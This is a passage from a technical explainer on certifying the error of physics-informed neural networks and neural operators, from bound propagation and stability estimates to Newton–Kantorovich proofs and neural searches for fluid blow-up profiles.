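| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 320 |

These rates assume exact values of f. If the values are noisy and f has two derivatives in three dimensions, the regression rate would require about 3,200 times as many points for each additional digit of accuracy, instead of 32 times. PINNs usually avoid this increase because f is often a known formula.

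*Convergence and error control of consistent PINNs for elliptic PDEs* determines the best possible error under a much wider range of assumptions, known as Besov classes. These classes include functions that are rough in a few places and smooth elsewhere. The paper measures the error in the energy norm, which for Poisson's equation includes the gradient.

### A loss that matches the error

A method may fall short of the best possible error because its loss measures the wrong quantity. For Poisson's equation with exact boundary values, the L² norm of the gradient error equals the H⁻¹ norm of the residual R. The H⁻¹ norm is the largest value of ∫ R·v over all functions v that vanish on the boundary and whose gradient has L² norm 1. This norm gives less weight to rapid oscillations. On the unit interval, the residual sin(kπx) has an L² norm of 0.71 for every k, but its H⁻¹ norm is 0.71/(kπ),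 which is 0.23 for k = 1 and 0.0023 for k = 100.

The usual loss is the same for these two residuals, although one causes a gradient error a hundred times larger than the other. An optimiser may therefore use many steps to reduce oscillations that hardly affect the solution. On the boundary, however, the usual L² penalty is too weak to control the gradient, and the matching norm is H^(1/2). Together, the H⁻¹ norm of the residual and the H^(1/2) norm of the boundary mismatch bound the energy error from above and, up to a constant, from below.

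Bonito and colleagues call a loss consistent if it fits the equation in this way, and they propose one that uses only point values. They prove that minimising it over suitable networks achieves the best possible error for the given number of points. The result requires networks that can approximate the solution well enough and an optimiser that finds the minimum. They also analyse variants of the loss that are easier to compute.

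## Certifying the error of one trained network

Bounds on the number of sample points require many points because they must cover the worst network that training might produce. After training, the error bound only has to hold for one network, whose weights are known. A computer can then calculate an upper bound on that network's residual over the whole domain, including between the collocation points. Combined with a stability estimate, this gives a certified bound on the solution error.

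Mukherjee and colleagues do this for six equations, in four steps:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Cut the domain into small cells and compute a bound on the residual that holds throughout each cell. The largest of these bounds holds over the whole domain.
3. Bound the mismatch in the boundary and initial conditions in the same way.
4. Insert these bounds into a stability estimate for the equation.

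### Bounding the residual over a cell

The small candidate solution ŷ(t) = 1 − tanh(t) for the running example, y′ + y = 0 with y(0) = 1, illustrates step 2. It has the right value at t = 0, and its slope is −(1 − tanh² t), so its residual simplifies to tanh² t − tanh t, which lies between −0.25 and 0. The residual of a network with hundreds of units doesn't simplify this way, so a program has to work from the separate parts.

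Interval arithmetic is the simplest method. For t between 0 and 1, tanh t lies between 0 and 0.762, so ŷ lies between 0.238 and 1 and its slope lies between −1 and −0.419. Adding the lower ends of these two ranges, and likewise the upper ends, shows that the residual lies between −0.762 and 0.581. These bounds are correct but much too wide. The upper bound, for example, combines the largest value of ŷ, at t = 0, with the largest slope, at t = 1.

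Smaller cells tighten the bound on the size of the residual, to 0.324 with ten equal cells and 0.258 with 100. Multiplying 0.258 by the stability constant of 0.63 gives a certified error bound of 0.164. The actual error reaches 0.129.

Linear bounds are tighter on the same cells. On the cell from 0.5 to 0.6, interval arithmetic bounds the residual between −0.324 and −0.173. Over this cell, tanh t and its derivative, 1 − tanh² t, each lie above the chord joining their end values and below their tangent at the midpoint. The tangents have slopes of 0.75 and almost −0.75, so the slopes nearly cancel when the two functions are added. The resulting bounds on the residual are −0.2501 and −0.2485, and its true range is from −0.2500 to −0.2486.

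CROWN, developed in 2018 to test image classifiers, extends this to many layers. It first computes the range of inputs that each unit can receive over the cell and encloses the activation function between two lines over that range. To get an upper bound on the output, it then works backwards from the last layer, replacing each unit by its upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear function of the coordinates, whose maximum over the cell lies at a corner. The program autoLiRPA, which Mukherjee and colleagues use for their PDEs, automates such calculations.

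The residual also contains derivatives of the network. The chain rule expresses them in terms of the same weights and the derivatives of tanh, which can also be bounded above and below by lines. Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, introduced ∂-CROWN, a method for bounding these derivatives. It reuses the bounds already computed for each layer instead of substituting all the way back for every derivative, so its computation grows linearly with the number of layers rather than quadratically.

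Products such as u·uₓ in Burgers' equation need a different method. If u is at least a and uₓ is at least c, then (u − a)(uₓ − c) cannot be negative. Expanding this gives u·uₓ ≥ c·u + a·uₓ − ac, a lower bound that is linear in u and uₓ because a and c are constants. Three similar inequalities give the other bounds.

∂-CROWN also chooses which cells to split. It estimates the range of the residual from random samples, finds the cell whose certified bound exceeds that range by the most, splits it and repeats. On Burgers' equation, with 10,000 seconds of computation, it bounded the squared residual by 13. In the same time, interval arithmetic, which is faster per cell but looser, gave a bound of 2,780, and the general method behind autoLiRPA gave 178.

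Eiras and colleagues got far better bounds from much longer runs, with two million splits each. They did these runs on a laptop for four trained networks with five to eight hidden layers.

| Equation | Largest squared residual, 10,000 samples | Same, 1,000,000 samples | Certified bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
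| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The diffusion–sorption equation describes how contaminants spread in groundwater, and the network for it came from a published benchmark. The network's residual is very large in a region that 10,000 random points all missed and that probably covers less than 0.03 per cent of the domain. This is the weakness of fresh test points described earlier, occurring in a network trained for ordinary use.

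The Allen–Cahn row shows why a certified residual is not enough to give a useful error bound. The residual bound is almost exact, because sampling already finds a residual of about 3.3, yet the network's average error is only 0.008. The stability estimate that Mukherjee and colleagues use for this equation would turn the certified figures into an error bound of about 100, for a solution whose values lie between −1 and 1. Eiras and colleagues do not claim to certify the solution error, but they found that the largest residual and the largest solution error tended to fall together as they trained a network on Burgers' equation.

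### Searching for a violation

The program dReal instead starts from a threshold proposed by the user and searches for a location where the residual exceeds it. It uses interval arithmetic to discard every box in which a violation is impossible, splits the remaining boxes and repeats. If no boxes remain, the residual stays below the threshold everywhere. If a box becomes smaller than a preset tolerance without being discarded, dReal reports it as a possible violation.

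For the candidate 1 − tanh(t), the search would succeed with a threshold of 0.26, since cells of width 0.01 are small enough to discard. With a threshold of 0.24, a tiny box near t = 0.55 would remain. To find a good bound, the user lowers the threshold until the search fails.

### From a certified residual to a certified error

Poisson's equation on the unit square is the simplest case to work through in full. Mukherjee and colleagues solve Δu = sin(πx)·sin(πy) with u = 0 on the boundary, using an extreme learning machine with 1,600 hidden units. With autoLiRPA on a grid of 100 × 100 cells, they certify that the residual never exceeds 0.0321. In a separate run, they certify that the boundary values are wrong by at most 0.0000174.

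Proposition 7 of the paper supplies the stability constant. If the domain fits inside a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions, the constant is ρ²/(2n). This generalises the parabola from the one-dimensional case: the function (ρ² − |x|²)/(2n), with x measured from the centre of the ball, has Laplacian −1 and height ρ²/(2n). The unit square fits inside a disk with ρ² = 1/2, so the constant is 1/8, and the error is at most

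0.0321/8 + 0.0000174 = 0.00403.

The solution is at most 0.051 in absolute value, so this bound guarantees that the network's error is within 8 per cent of the peak value. The constant 1/8 is larger than necessary. The best constant for the unit square is about 0.0737, the maximum of the solution of −Δp = 1 with zero boundary values, and using it would lower the bound to 0.00238.

Mukherjee and colleagues compare their bound of 0.00403 with a "reference error" of 0.00180 and conclude that the bound is not much too large. But the reference error is itself an upper bound, computed with autoLiRPA, on the difference between the network and the known solution. The actual error is probably far smaller, since the heat-equation networks described earlier, which had the same type and width, had errors below 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the Poisson network is similarly accurate, both figures are large mostly because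 bound propagation gives loose bounds.

The table gives the results for all five PDEs. The time is for computing the residual bound alone on one H100 graphics processor, which is most of the computation.

| Equation | Certified residual | Time | Stated error bound | Reference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.0321 | 45 min | 0.00403 | 0.00180 |
| Heat, one dimension | 0.00316 | 34 min | 0.00345 | 0.00266 |
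| Wave, one dimension | 0.000072 | 34 min | 0.00047 | 0.00025 |
| Allen–Cahn, one dimension | 0.0228 | 45 min | 0.0409 | 0.0219 |
| Elasticity, two dimensions | 0.00508 | 80 min | 0.0155 | 0.0106 |

(The published table appears to swap the residual and the boundary or initial error in the last two rows. Only the reading given here reproduces the stated bounds.)

The error bound for the heat equation is 0.00345. The residual contributes at most 0.00316 per unit of time up to the final time of 1, and the larger of the initial and boundary mismatches adds 0.00029. An L² estimate gives a bound of 0.00745. Integrating the certified bounds cell by cell, instead of using the largest one everywhere, lowers that to 0.00363.

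The last three bounds need corrections. For the wave equation, the proof omits a factor of √2 when it goes from the energy of the error to the error itself, so the bound could rise to 0.00066. For Allen–Cahn, the certified values are described as uniform bounds, but the stability estimate uses L² norms over an interval of length 2. Converting the uniform bounds to L² norms adds another factor of √2 and raises the bound to 0.058.

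The elasticity bound has a more serious gap. Its stability estimate requires the H^(1/2) norm of the boundary mismatch, but the paper substitutes a multiple of the largest mismatch. This is invalid because a mismatch of fixed height can have an arbitrarily large H^(1/2) norm if it oscillates rapidly enough along the boundary. Certifying the slope of the mismatch along the boundary as well would close the gap.

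### How the bound loosens with stiffness

The sixth example is the Van der Pol oscillator, a pair of equations for a position x₁ and a velocity x₂:

x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ + μ(1 − x₁²)x₂.

Raising μ makes the system stiffer, meaning that it mixes fast and slow changes. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a network with two layers of ten units on the time interval from 0 to 1 and used dReal to certify its residual. The measured errors are differences from a standard numerical solution.

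| μ | Measured error | Certified bound, x₁ | Certified bound, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.0166 | 0.0169 |
| 2 | 0.00021 | 0.0162 | 0.0296 |
| 3 | 0.00019 | 0.0236 | 0.0694 |
| 4 | 0.00070 | 0.0306 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 0.00122 | 0.0413 | 0.232 |

As μ increases from 1 to 5, the measured error grows fourfold and the bound on x₂ grows fourteenfold. At μ = 5, the bound is 190 times the measured error.

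The basic estimate for an equation u′ = F(u) multiplies an initial error by e^(LT), where L is the Lipschitz constant of F and T is the final time. With L = 5 and T = 2, that factor is 22,026. To limit this growth, Mukherjee and colleagues split the time interval into short pieces, enclose the solution on each piece, and use separate constants for the effect of each variable on the other.

Bounds of this kind also depend on the largest residual, which training does not directly reduce. In a related run with μ = 1 on the interval from 0 to 7, the mean squared residual was of order 10⁻⁶, so a typical residual was about 0.001. But the largest sampled residual of a network with two layers of ten units was 0.095.

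### Error majorants

For many equations there is a way to bound the error that avoids the residual's second derivatives. It uses an auxiliary function that approximates the flux of the true solution, such as the flow of heat. Take −u″ = f on the interval from 0 to 1 with u = 0 at both ends, and a candidate û with the correct end values. Let w = u − û be the error, and let y be any differentiable function. Multiplying the equation by w and integrating by parts gives

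∫ (w′)² = ∫ w·f − ∫ w′·û′.

The integral of w·y′ + w′·y is zero because w vanishes at both ends. Adding it to the right-hand side gives

∫ (w′)² = ∫ w·(f + y′) + ∫ w′·(y − û′).

Each integral on the right is at most the product of two L² norms, and the norm of w is at most 1/π times that of w′. Dividing by the norm of w′ leaves

‖u′ − û′‖ ≤ (1/π)·‖f + y′‖ + ‖y − û′‖.

The right-hand side is computable. The inequality holds for every y, with equality when y = u′. Choosing y = û′ gives the ordinary bound, 1/π times the residual norm, which can be much larger than the error. For example, if the error is a small multiple of sin(100πx), the residual bound is 100 times too large, but taking y to be a good approximation to u′ removes nearly all of the excess.

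An upper bound of this type is called an error majorant. In *ASTRAL*, Fanaskov, Yu and colleagues (2024) train one network for the solution and another for the auxiliary function, using the majorant as the loss. Training then directly reduces an upper bound on the error, and the final loss estimates how accurate the solution is. (Their one-dimensional formula has a sign error, with −y′ in place of y′, but their two-dimensional formulas do not.)

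The tests covered 100 random problems for each of several equations. For the diffusion equation, the residual correlated only weakly with the gradient error across the domain, at 0.22 on average. The part of the majorant that compares the two networks had a correlation of 0.82. Replacing the residual loss reduced the relative error from 5.5 to 0.45 per cent on a version of Maxwell's equations, but raised it from 0.26 to 0.8 per cent on an L-shaped domain.

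The majorant's tightness depends heavily on the equation. The average bound was about twice the average error for convection–diffusion, 4 times for the L-shaped domain, 11 times for Maxwell's equations and about 25 times for a diffusion problem close to losing its ellipticity. The abstract mentions only factors of 1.5 and 1.7.

These figures are also not certified bounds, because Fanaskov and colleagues evaluate the integrals numerically. They acknowledge that a network may overfit the integration points, in which case the computed "upper bound" falls below the true error. Bound propagation could enclose the integrals cell by cell. It should work better here than for the residual, since the majorant contains only first derivatives.

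### Lower bounds

An upper bound of 0.2 does not tell the user whether the error is 0.19 or 0.0001. Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, add a lower bound for ordinary differential equations. For a single equation u′ = F(u), suppose that the slope of F lies between ℓ and μ wherever the true solution and the network go. If e₀ is the size of the initial error and the residual never exceeds r, the error at time t is at least

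e^(ℓt)·e₀ − r·(e^(ℓt) − 1)/ℓ

and at most the same expression with μ in place of ℓ and a plus sign in place of the minus. (For systems, ℓ and μ come from the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the matrix of derivatives.)

If a network approximates the solution of u′ = 2u with an initial error of 0.01 and a residual of at most 0.001, its error at t = 1 lies between 0.0707 and 0.0771. The initial error grows over time, and the residual is too small to cancel it.

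The upper bound is also tighter than the one with a Lipschitz constant, which does not depend on the sign of the slope. In the running example, the slope of F is −1, but its Lipschitz constant is 1. Over a time interval of length 10, the error is at most 22,025 times the residual by the Lipschitz estimate, but at most the residual itself by the estimate with μ = −1.

If the network satisfies the initial condition exactly, then e₀ = 0 and the lower bound is useless. This is unavoidable when we know only that the residual is at most r, because the residual might be zero. For linear systems, Huseynov and colleagues recover a lower bound by using the residual's sign as well as its size. For example, the residual of the candidate 1 − tanh(t) is never positive, so its contributions to the error cannot cancel, and they add up to an error of −0.129 at t = 1.

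### Bounds at a chosen point

Sometimes a user needs the solution at only one point, such as the temperature at a sensor. Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026) compute intervals guaranteed to contain such values in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. Residuals sampled at finitely many points cannot certify the solution's value at another point, so their networks output only the values at the nodes of a mesh, and the approximate solution is linear between them.

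The finite element method gives a linear system A·U = b for the nodal values. If the network outputs Û instead, the discrete residual is r = A·Û − b, and the error relative to the finite element solution is A⁻¹r. Finding the error at one node requires solving only one system for a vector z of sensitivities, then computing the sum of zᵢrᵢ.

Suppose a network is trained to solve −u″ = 1 on the unit interval with zero end values, and it outputs 0.10, 0.12 and 0.09 at the nodes 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The residuals are 0.07, −0.05 and −0.01, and the sensitivities for the midpoint are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125. The weighted sum, −0.005, is the network's error at the midpoint relative to the finite element solution, so the correct finite element value there is 0.125.

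A separate estimate must then bound the difference between the finite element solution and the true one. Anwer and colleagues make this estimate fully computable for one-dimensional reaction–diffusion equations. They concede that, for a single linear problem, their method has no advantage over solving the finite element system directly. They intend it for networks that predict solutions for many different loads or shapes, and for nonlinear problems.

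### Neural operators

A neural operator is a network that takes a function as input, such as the source term of an equation, and outputs the corresponding solution, so each new problem does not need its own training run. In practice it runs on a grid, and ordinary bound propagation certifies it only at the grid points.

*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) shows that evaluating an operator on a grid can be misleading. The example adds the perturbation 0.1·(1 − cos(16πx)) to an input that the grid version of the operator samples at eight evenly spaced points. The perturbation is zero at all eight, so the grid version's output does not change. The exact operator integrates its input over the whole interval, and its output shifts by 0.1 everywhere.

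The method bounds these integrals directly, including the error of the numerical integration. For a fixed input, it then certifies the residual and boundary mismatch, and applies a stability estimate. The whole calculation took less than ten minutes for each equation on one B300 graphics processor.

| Equation | Norm | Certified residual | Certified error bound | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
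| Poisson, one dimension | uniform | 0.111 | 0.0162 | 0.0031 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | uniform | 2.94 | 0.372 | 0.0049 |
| Burgers | L² | 0.270 | 1.02 | 0.0024 |
| Helmholtz | uniform | 0.283 | 18.03 | 0.0007 |

The residual bounds here are very tight. For the one-dimensional Poisson problem, the largest residual is known to within 0.00002. The error bounds are loose because the last step assumes that the residual has the shape that would cause the largest error. The Helmholtz problem is close to resonance, so its stability constant is about 64, and the error bound is 26,000 times the measured error.

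A certified residual can show that a model is failing. Hsiang and colleagues applied an operator repeatedly to predict the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos. The certified residual stayed below 10 for eight steps and then jumped to about 100,000. The lower bounds rose with the upper bounds, so the jump came from the model, not the certificate.

The largest network they certified is a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. They proved, in a calculation that took 3.6 hours, that its six-hour forecast for one afternoon in July 2023 does not exceed 47.24 °C anywhere in a rectangle containing California. This bound does not measure how close the forecast is to the actual weather. No closed-form equation is available to check the model against, so it has no residual to certify.

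### Dimension, depth and rounding

The number of cells grows quickly with the dimension. The Poisson certificate of Mukherjee and colleagues took 45 minutes for 10,000 cells. At the same speed, a grid with 100 cells per axis would take three days with three axes and ten months with four (three space dimensions and time). Splitting cells only where the bounds are loose greatly reduces the computation, but ∂-CROWN still took days or weeks for equations with one space dimension.

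Deeper networks are also harder to certify, because each layer adds slack to the bounds. Eiras and colleagues expect higher derivatives to make this worse, since differentiating a network in effect adds layers. Hsiang and colleagues report that the slack grows exponentially with the number of layers when the inputs are uncertain. They could certify the weather model only for a single fixed input.

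Rounding error is a smaller concern numerically, but it matters for a proof. A strict certificate requires rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Hsiang and colleagues leave this to future work, so their bounds hold in exact arithmetic but not necessarily in computer arithmetic.

Even a perfect residual bound would be of little use for some equations. Worst-case errors in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation grow exponentially with time, and the steady Burgers equation at low viscosity has the enormous stability constant described earlier. A stability estimate also assumes that there is an exact solution to compare the network with, and for many nonlinear equations nobody has proved that one exists.

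## Proving that a true solution lies near a network

The Newton–Kantorovich theorem, which Leonid Kantorovich published in the 1940s, can establish that an exact solution exists and how close it is to an approximate one, using calculations at and around the approximate solution. It does not assume beforehand that the equation has a solution or that a global stability estimate holds.

Write the equation as F(u) = 0, so that F(û) is the residual of a candidate û. The theorem needs three numbers:

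- δ bounds the residual norm of û, for example by the interval methods described earlier.
- K bounds the inverse of the linearised equation at û. The linearisation DF(û) turns a small change v in the candidate into the first-order change g in the residual. The bound means that v is never larger than K times g.
- M bounds how fast the linearisation changes. If two functions near û are a distance d apart, their linearisations differ by at most M·d.

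If K²Mδ is at most 1/2, the equation has an exact solution within a distance

r = (1 − √(1 − 2K²Mδ)) / (KM)

of û.

The equation u² = 2 with the guess 1.4 is a simple example. Let F(u) = u² − 2, so F(1.4) = −0.04 and δ = 0.04. The slope of F at 1.4 is 2.8, so K = 1/2.8 ≈ 0.357, and the slope changes at the rate M = 2. Then K²Mδ is about 0.01, well below 1/2, and r is about 0.0144. The true distance from 1.4 to √2 is 0.0142. The theorem also rules out any other solution within (1 + √(1 − 2K²Mδ))/(KM) of the guess, which is 2.79 here, and the other root, −√2, is 2.81 away.

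The proof uses a simplified form of Newton's method, T(u) = u − DF(û)⁻¹F(u), which keeps the slope fixed at û. In the example, it goes from 1.4 to 1.4143 and then to 1.41421. The first step has length at most Kδ. For any u within r of û, the curvature of F adds at most KMr²/2, so T(u) also stays within r of û provided that

Kδ + KMr²/2 ≤ r.

An r satisfying this inequality exists exactly when K²Mδ ≤ 1/2, and the formula above gives the smallest such r. If K²Mδ is strictly less than 1/2, T also brings any two functions in this region closer together by a fixed factor. Applying T repeatedly therefore gives functions that converge to one that T leaves unchanged, and that function solves the equation.

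The equation u² + c = 0, with c positive, shows why the limit cannot be higher than 1/2. It has no real solution, yet K²Mδ at a nonzero guess a is 1/2 + c/(2a²), which can be as close to 1/2 as we like. The same equation shows that a small residual does not imply that a solution exists, since the guess 0 has a residual of only 10⁻⁶ when c = 10⁻⁶. But failing the test does not prove that there is no solution. For u² = 2, K²Mδ is 0.73 at the guess 0.9, although √2 is a solution.

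### An equation with two solutions

The same calculation works for a differential equation. A simple model of a material that generates heat as it warms is

−u″ = eᵘ for x between 0 and 1, with u = 0 at both ends.

It has two solutions, which peak at about 0.14 and 4.09, so no global stability estimate can hold. Suppose we did not know whether a solution existed and had only the candidate û = 0.536x(1 − x).

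The residual is 1.072 − e^û, and its size is at most δ = 0.072. The linearised equation is −v″ − e^û·v = g. The earlier parabola argument for Poisson's equation bounds the largest value of v by 1/8 of the largest value of g + e^û·v. Since e^û is at most 1.144, this gives K = 0.125/(1 − 0.143) = 0.146. We can take M = 1.17 for functions within 0.02 of û.

Therefore K²Mδ is about 0.0018, and an exact solution lies within 0.0105 of the candidate everywhere. The actual distance is about 0.0065.

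This argument does not involve the second solution. It requires the linearised equation to be invertible at one function, rather than uniqueness and stability for all functions. The conclusion is also local, because a candidate near the second solution would need its own values of δ, K and M. If we multiply eᵘ by a factor and raise that factor towards about 3.51, the two solutions merge and K grows without limit. No solution exists above that value.

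### Bounding the inverse

The residual has to be at most 1/(2K²M), so a tenfold increase in K makes this limit a hundred times smaller. With K = 1,000 and M = 10, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁸.

This condition is stricter than what a global stability estimate requires. For the steady Burgers equation with viscosity 0.1, the error can be 1,800 times the residual norm. With that constant, a stability estimate would bound the error by 0.018 when the residual norm is 10⁻⁵. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem would give no bound for the same residual, because K²Mδ would be about 32 even with M = 1.

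The bound K on the inverse is usually harder to obtain than the bound δ on the residual. The residual is one known function that can be checked directly. Bounding the inverse requires showing that no change to the candidate leaves the residual almost unchanged, and the candidate can change in infinitely many independent ways. Training does not provide this bound. In the heat example, K was easy to obtain only because the nonlinear term was weak.

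In practice, researchers choose an approximate inverse A and bound how far it is from the true one. They often compute A as a matrix for finitely many low-frequency waves and use a formula for the rest, where the highest derivative dominates. *Rigorous Validation of Cusp Bifurcations of Stationary Periodic Patterns* (2026) states the corresponding theorem with three bounds: Y for the size of A·F(û), Z₁ for the difference between A·DF(û) and the identity, and Z₂ for how fast A·DF changes. It requires a radius r with

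Z₂r²/2 − (1 − Z₁)r + Y < 0 and Z₁ + Z₂r < 1.

For u² = 2, using A = 0.36 instead of 1/2.8 gives Y = 0.0144, Z₁ = 0.008 and Z₂ = 0.72, and the radius rises only from 0.0144 to 0.0146. A rough inverse is enough, provided that we can prove a bound on its error. Constructing A is harder on an unbounded domain, and *Rigorous computation of solutions of semi-linear PDEs on unbounded domains* (2023) devotes a large part of its method to this step.

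The proof assistant Lean can also check these steps. In *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method*, Fengyang Wang (2026) reduced the required bounds to finitely many inequalities between fractions, which Lean verifies. The examples include the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos.

These theorems apply however the candidate was produced. A researcher can therefore convert a trained network into a spline or a sum of waves, which is easier to analyse, and apply the theorem to the replacement. The error of the network itself is then at most the theorem's error bound plus the distance between the network and its replacement.

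### Searching for singularities in fluids

Networks have been most useful here for equations whose solutions might become infinite. A smooth flow develops a singularity, or blows up, if its velocity or a derivative of the velocity becomes infinite in finite time. A direct simulation cannot follow a quantity to infinity, so researchers often look for a self-similar solution, which keeps its shape as it shrinks and steepens.

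The equation uₜ + u·uₓ = 0, which is Burgers' equation without viscosity, shows how this works. Substituting

u = (1 − t)^λ · U(y), with y = x/(1 − t)^(1+λ),

gives an equation for a fixed profile U:

−λU + ((1 + λ)y + U)·U′ = 0.

The slope of u is U′/(1 − t), so it becomes infinite at t = 1 even though U is smooth. The nonzero profiles satisfy y = −U − C·U^(1+1/λ) for some constant C. With C = 1, the profile is smooth at y = 0 if λ = 1/2, which makes the last term U³, or if λ = 1/4, which makes it U⁵. Most other values of λ give a profile that is not smooth. The search therefore has to find λ and U together, which a PINN can do by treating λ as one more parameter.

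Some blow-ups are stable, meaning that slightly different starting data still lead to the same profile. The Burgers profile with λ = 1/2 is stable, but the one with λ = 1/4 is unstable because a small cubic term in the starting data grows under rescaling and leads to the λ = 1/2 profile instead. A simulation that steps through time drifts away from an unstable solution. A PINN trained on the profile equation avoids this drift because it takes no time steps.

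A Newton–Kantorovich proof can also succeed when the solution is unstable. The linearisation may have directions in which disturbances grow, as long as it has none in which the residual stays the same to first order. The profile equation has one direction that leaves the residual unchanged in this way, because if U(y) is a solution, so is U(ay)/a for every a > 0. A proof must first remove this direction, for example by fixing the value of U at y = 1. Fixing a nonzero value also rules out U = 0, which has zero residual but describes no blow-up.

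### The residuals that networks have reached

In 2023, Yongji Wang, Ching-Yao Lai, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Tristan Buckmaster used a PINN to find a self-similar profile for a fluid without viscosity inside a cylinder. Earlier simulations by Guo Luo and Thomas Hou had suggested that such a fluid, which obeys the Euler equations, blows up at the wall. Wang's team trained the network on the Boussinesq equations for a fluid with varying buoyancy, which closely match the Euler equations near the wall. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the profile's error was about 10⁻³, too large for a rigorous proof.

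The 2025 paper used 64-bit arithmetic, a more accurate optimiser and networks with the expected symmetries and decay built in. It studied the Boussinesq equations, the equations for flow through a porous medium, and the Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF) equation, a one-dimensional model of the Euler equations. The table gives the order of magnitude of the largest residual found on a dense grid.

| Equation | Profiles | Largest residual found |
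|---|---|---|
| CCF | stable and first unstable | 10⁻¹³ |
| CCF | second unstable | 10⁻⁷ |
| Porous medium | stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq | stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

A few months later, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) reported residuals of about 10⁻¹³ for very steep profiles of the CCF and porous-medium equations. It also confirmed a fourth unstable profile for the porous-medium equation.

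These profiles are candidates that have not yet been proved to lie near true solutions. The residuals come from grid points and are not certified, and the papers do not bound K. Wang, Bennani and colleagues tested the linearisation numerically and found that the n-th unstable profile had n growing directions, as expected, which is good evidence that the profiles approximate true solutions. They describe 10⁻¹³ as the accuracy that computer-assisted proofs currently require, but the requirement must vary between equations because K and M do.

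A proof for the CCF profiles would partly answer an open question about how strong friction can be without preventing blow-up. The friction term has a strength α between 1/2 and 1. The first unstable profile suggests that blow-up is possible up to α = 0.623, and the second suggests up to 0.68. In September 2025, Wang, Bennani and colleagues said a proof based on the first profile was still in preparation.

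### Which candidates have become theorems

Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou have proved that the Boussinesq equations and the Euler equations in a cylinder have solutions that blow up. *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations* (2026) describes the Boussinesq profile as first identified with PINNs and later established by their proof. According to *Singularity Formation* (2026), however, Chen and Hou computed their own approximate profile by running the rescaled equations forward in time until the solution settled down, so their proof did not certify the network.

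Their argument also differs from a direct search for an exact profile. They showed that a flow starting near the approximate profile stays near it until the blow-up. In a simplified version, the size E of the deviation satisfies

E′ ≤ −dE + CE² + δ,

where d is the rate at which the equation damps deviations, C measures the nonlinear effects and δ is the residual. If 4Cδ ≤ d², the deviation can never grow past the smaller root of CE² − dE + δ = 0. With K = 1/d and M = 2C, this is the Newton–Kantorovich condition K²Mδ ≤ 1/2 again, and the root is the same radius r. The damping rate has to be positive, however, so this version works directly only for stable profiles.

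In *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026) present a neural candidate solution and part of a proof for the Euler equations in unbounded space. They trained a PINN to a mean squared residual of about 10⁻¹⁰ and converted it into splines. They then used interval arithmetic to bound the splines' residual by about 10⁻⁵ in the L² norm and 10⁻³ in the uniform norm. These bounds are certified, unlike the figures in the table.

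Ganeshram and colleagues have not finished the stability part of the proof. They found damping in most of the domain, but two regions where the flow is nearly stationary need separate estimates. They still have to certify many constants and show that the damping outweighs the nonlinear terms and the residual. Until then, nobody knows whether an exact solution lies near their profile.

Other work has already shown that Euler flows in unbounded space can blow up without an external force. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* reported that nearly 100 AI agents had proved this. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu have since published a human-readable proof with a Lean version. But proving that some flow blows up does not show that this particular profile is close to an exact solution.

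### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations add viscosity to the Euler equations. OpenAI's September announcement was mainly about the Navier–Stokes equations, and gave a proof that a fluid starting from rest can blow up under a smooth external force. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) has since given a shorter construction.

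OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains that any flow satisfies the equations exactly if the external force is defined as the flow's residual. In the same way, the inaccurate candidate 1 − tanh(300t) exactly solves y′ + y = f if f is defined as the candidate's residual. The paper's proof therefore needs neither a zero residual nor a nearby solution. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up while its residual stays smooth. The official statement of the Millennium Prize problem allows such a force, a provision that Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls a "controversial loophole".

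Without a force, the residual must be zero, so an approximate solution is only a starting point. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, written with heavy use of AI, that the unforced equations also blow up. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) notes that the result covers smooth starting data that vanish outside a bounded region. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy, which is to build an approximate solution numerically and then use rigorous perturbation theory to turn it into an exact one. The solution is discretely self-similar, meaning its shape repeats each time the scale shrinks by a fixed factor.

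The Lean part of the proof, roughly 600,000 lines long, assumes that a suitable numerical profile exists. It proves that a good enough approximation implies a blow-up, and a separate calculation in 128-bit interval arithmetic has to show that the profile is good enough. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported the day after the release that neither the profile nor this calculation was public yet, although the paper said the profile would be released soon.

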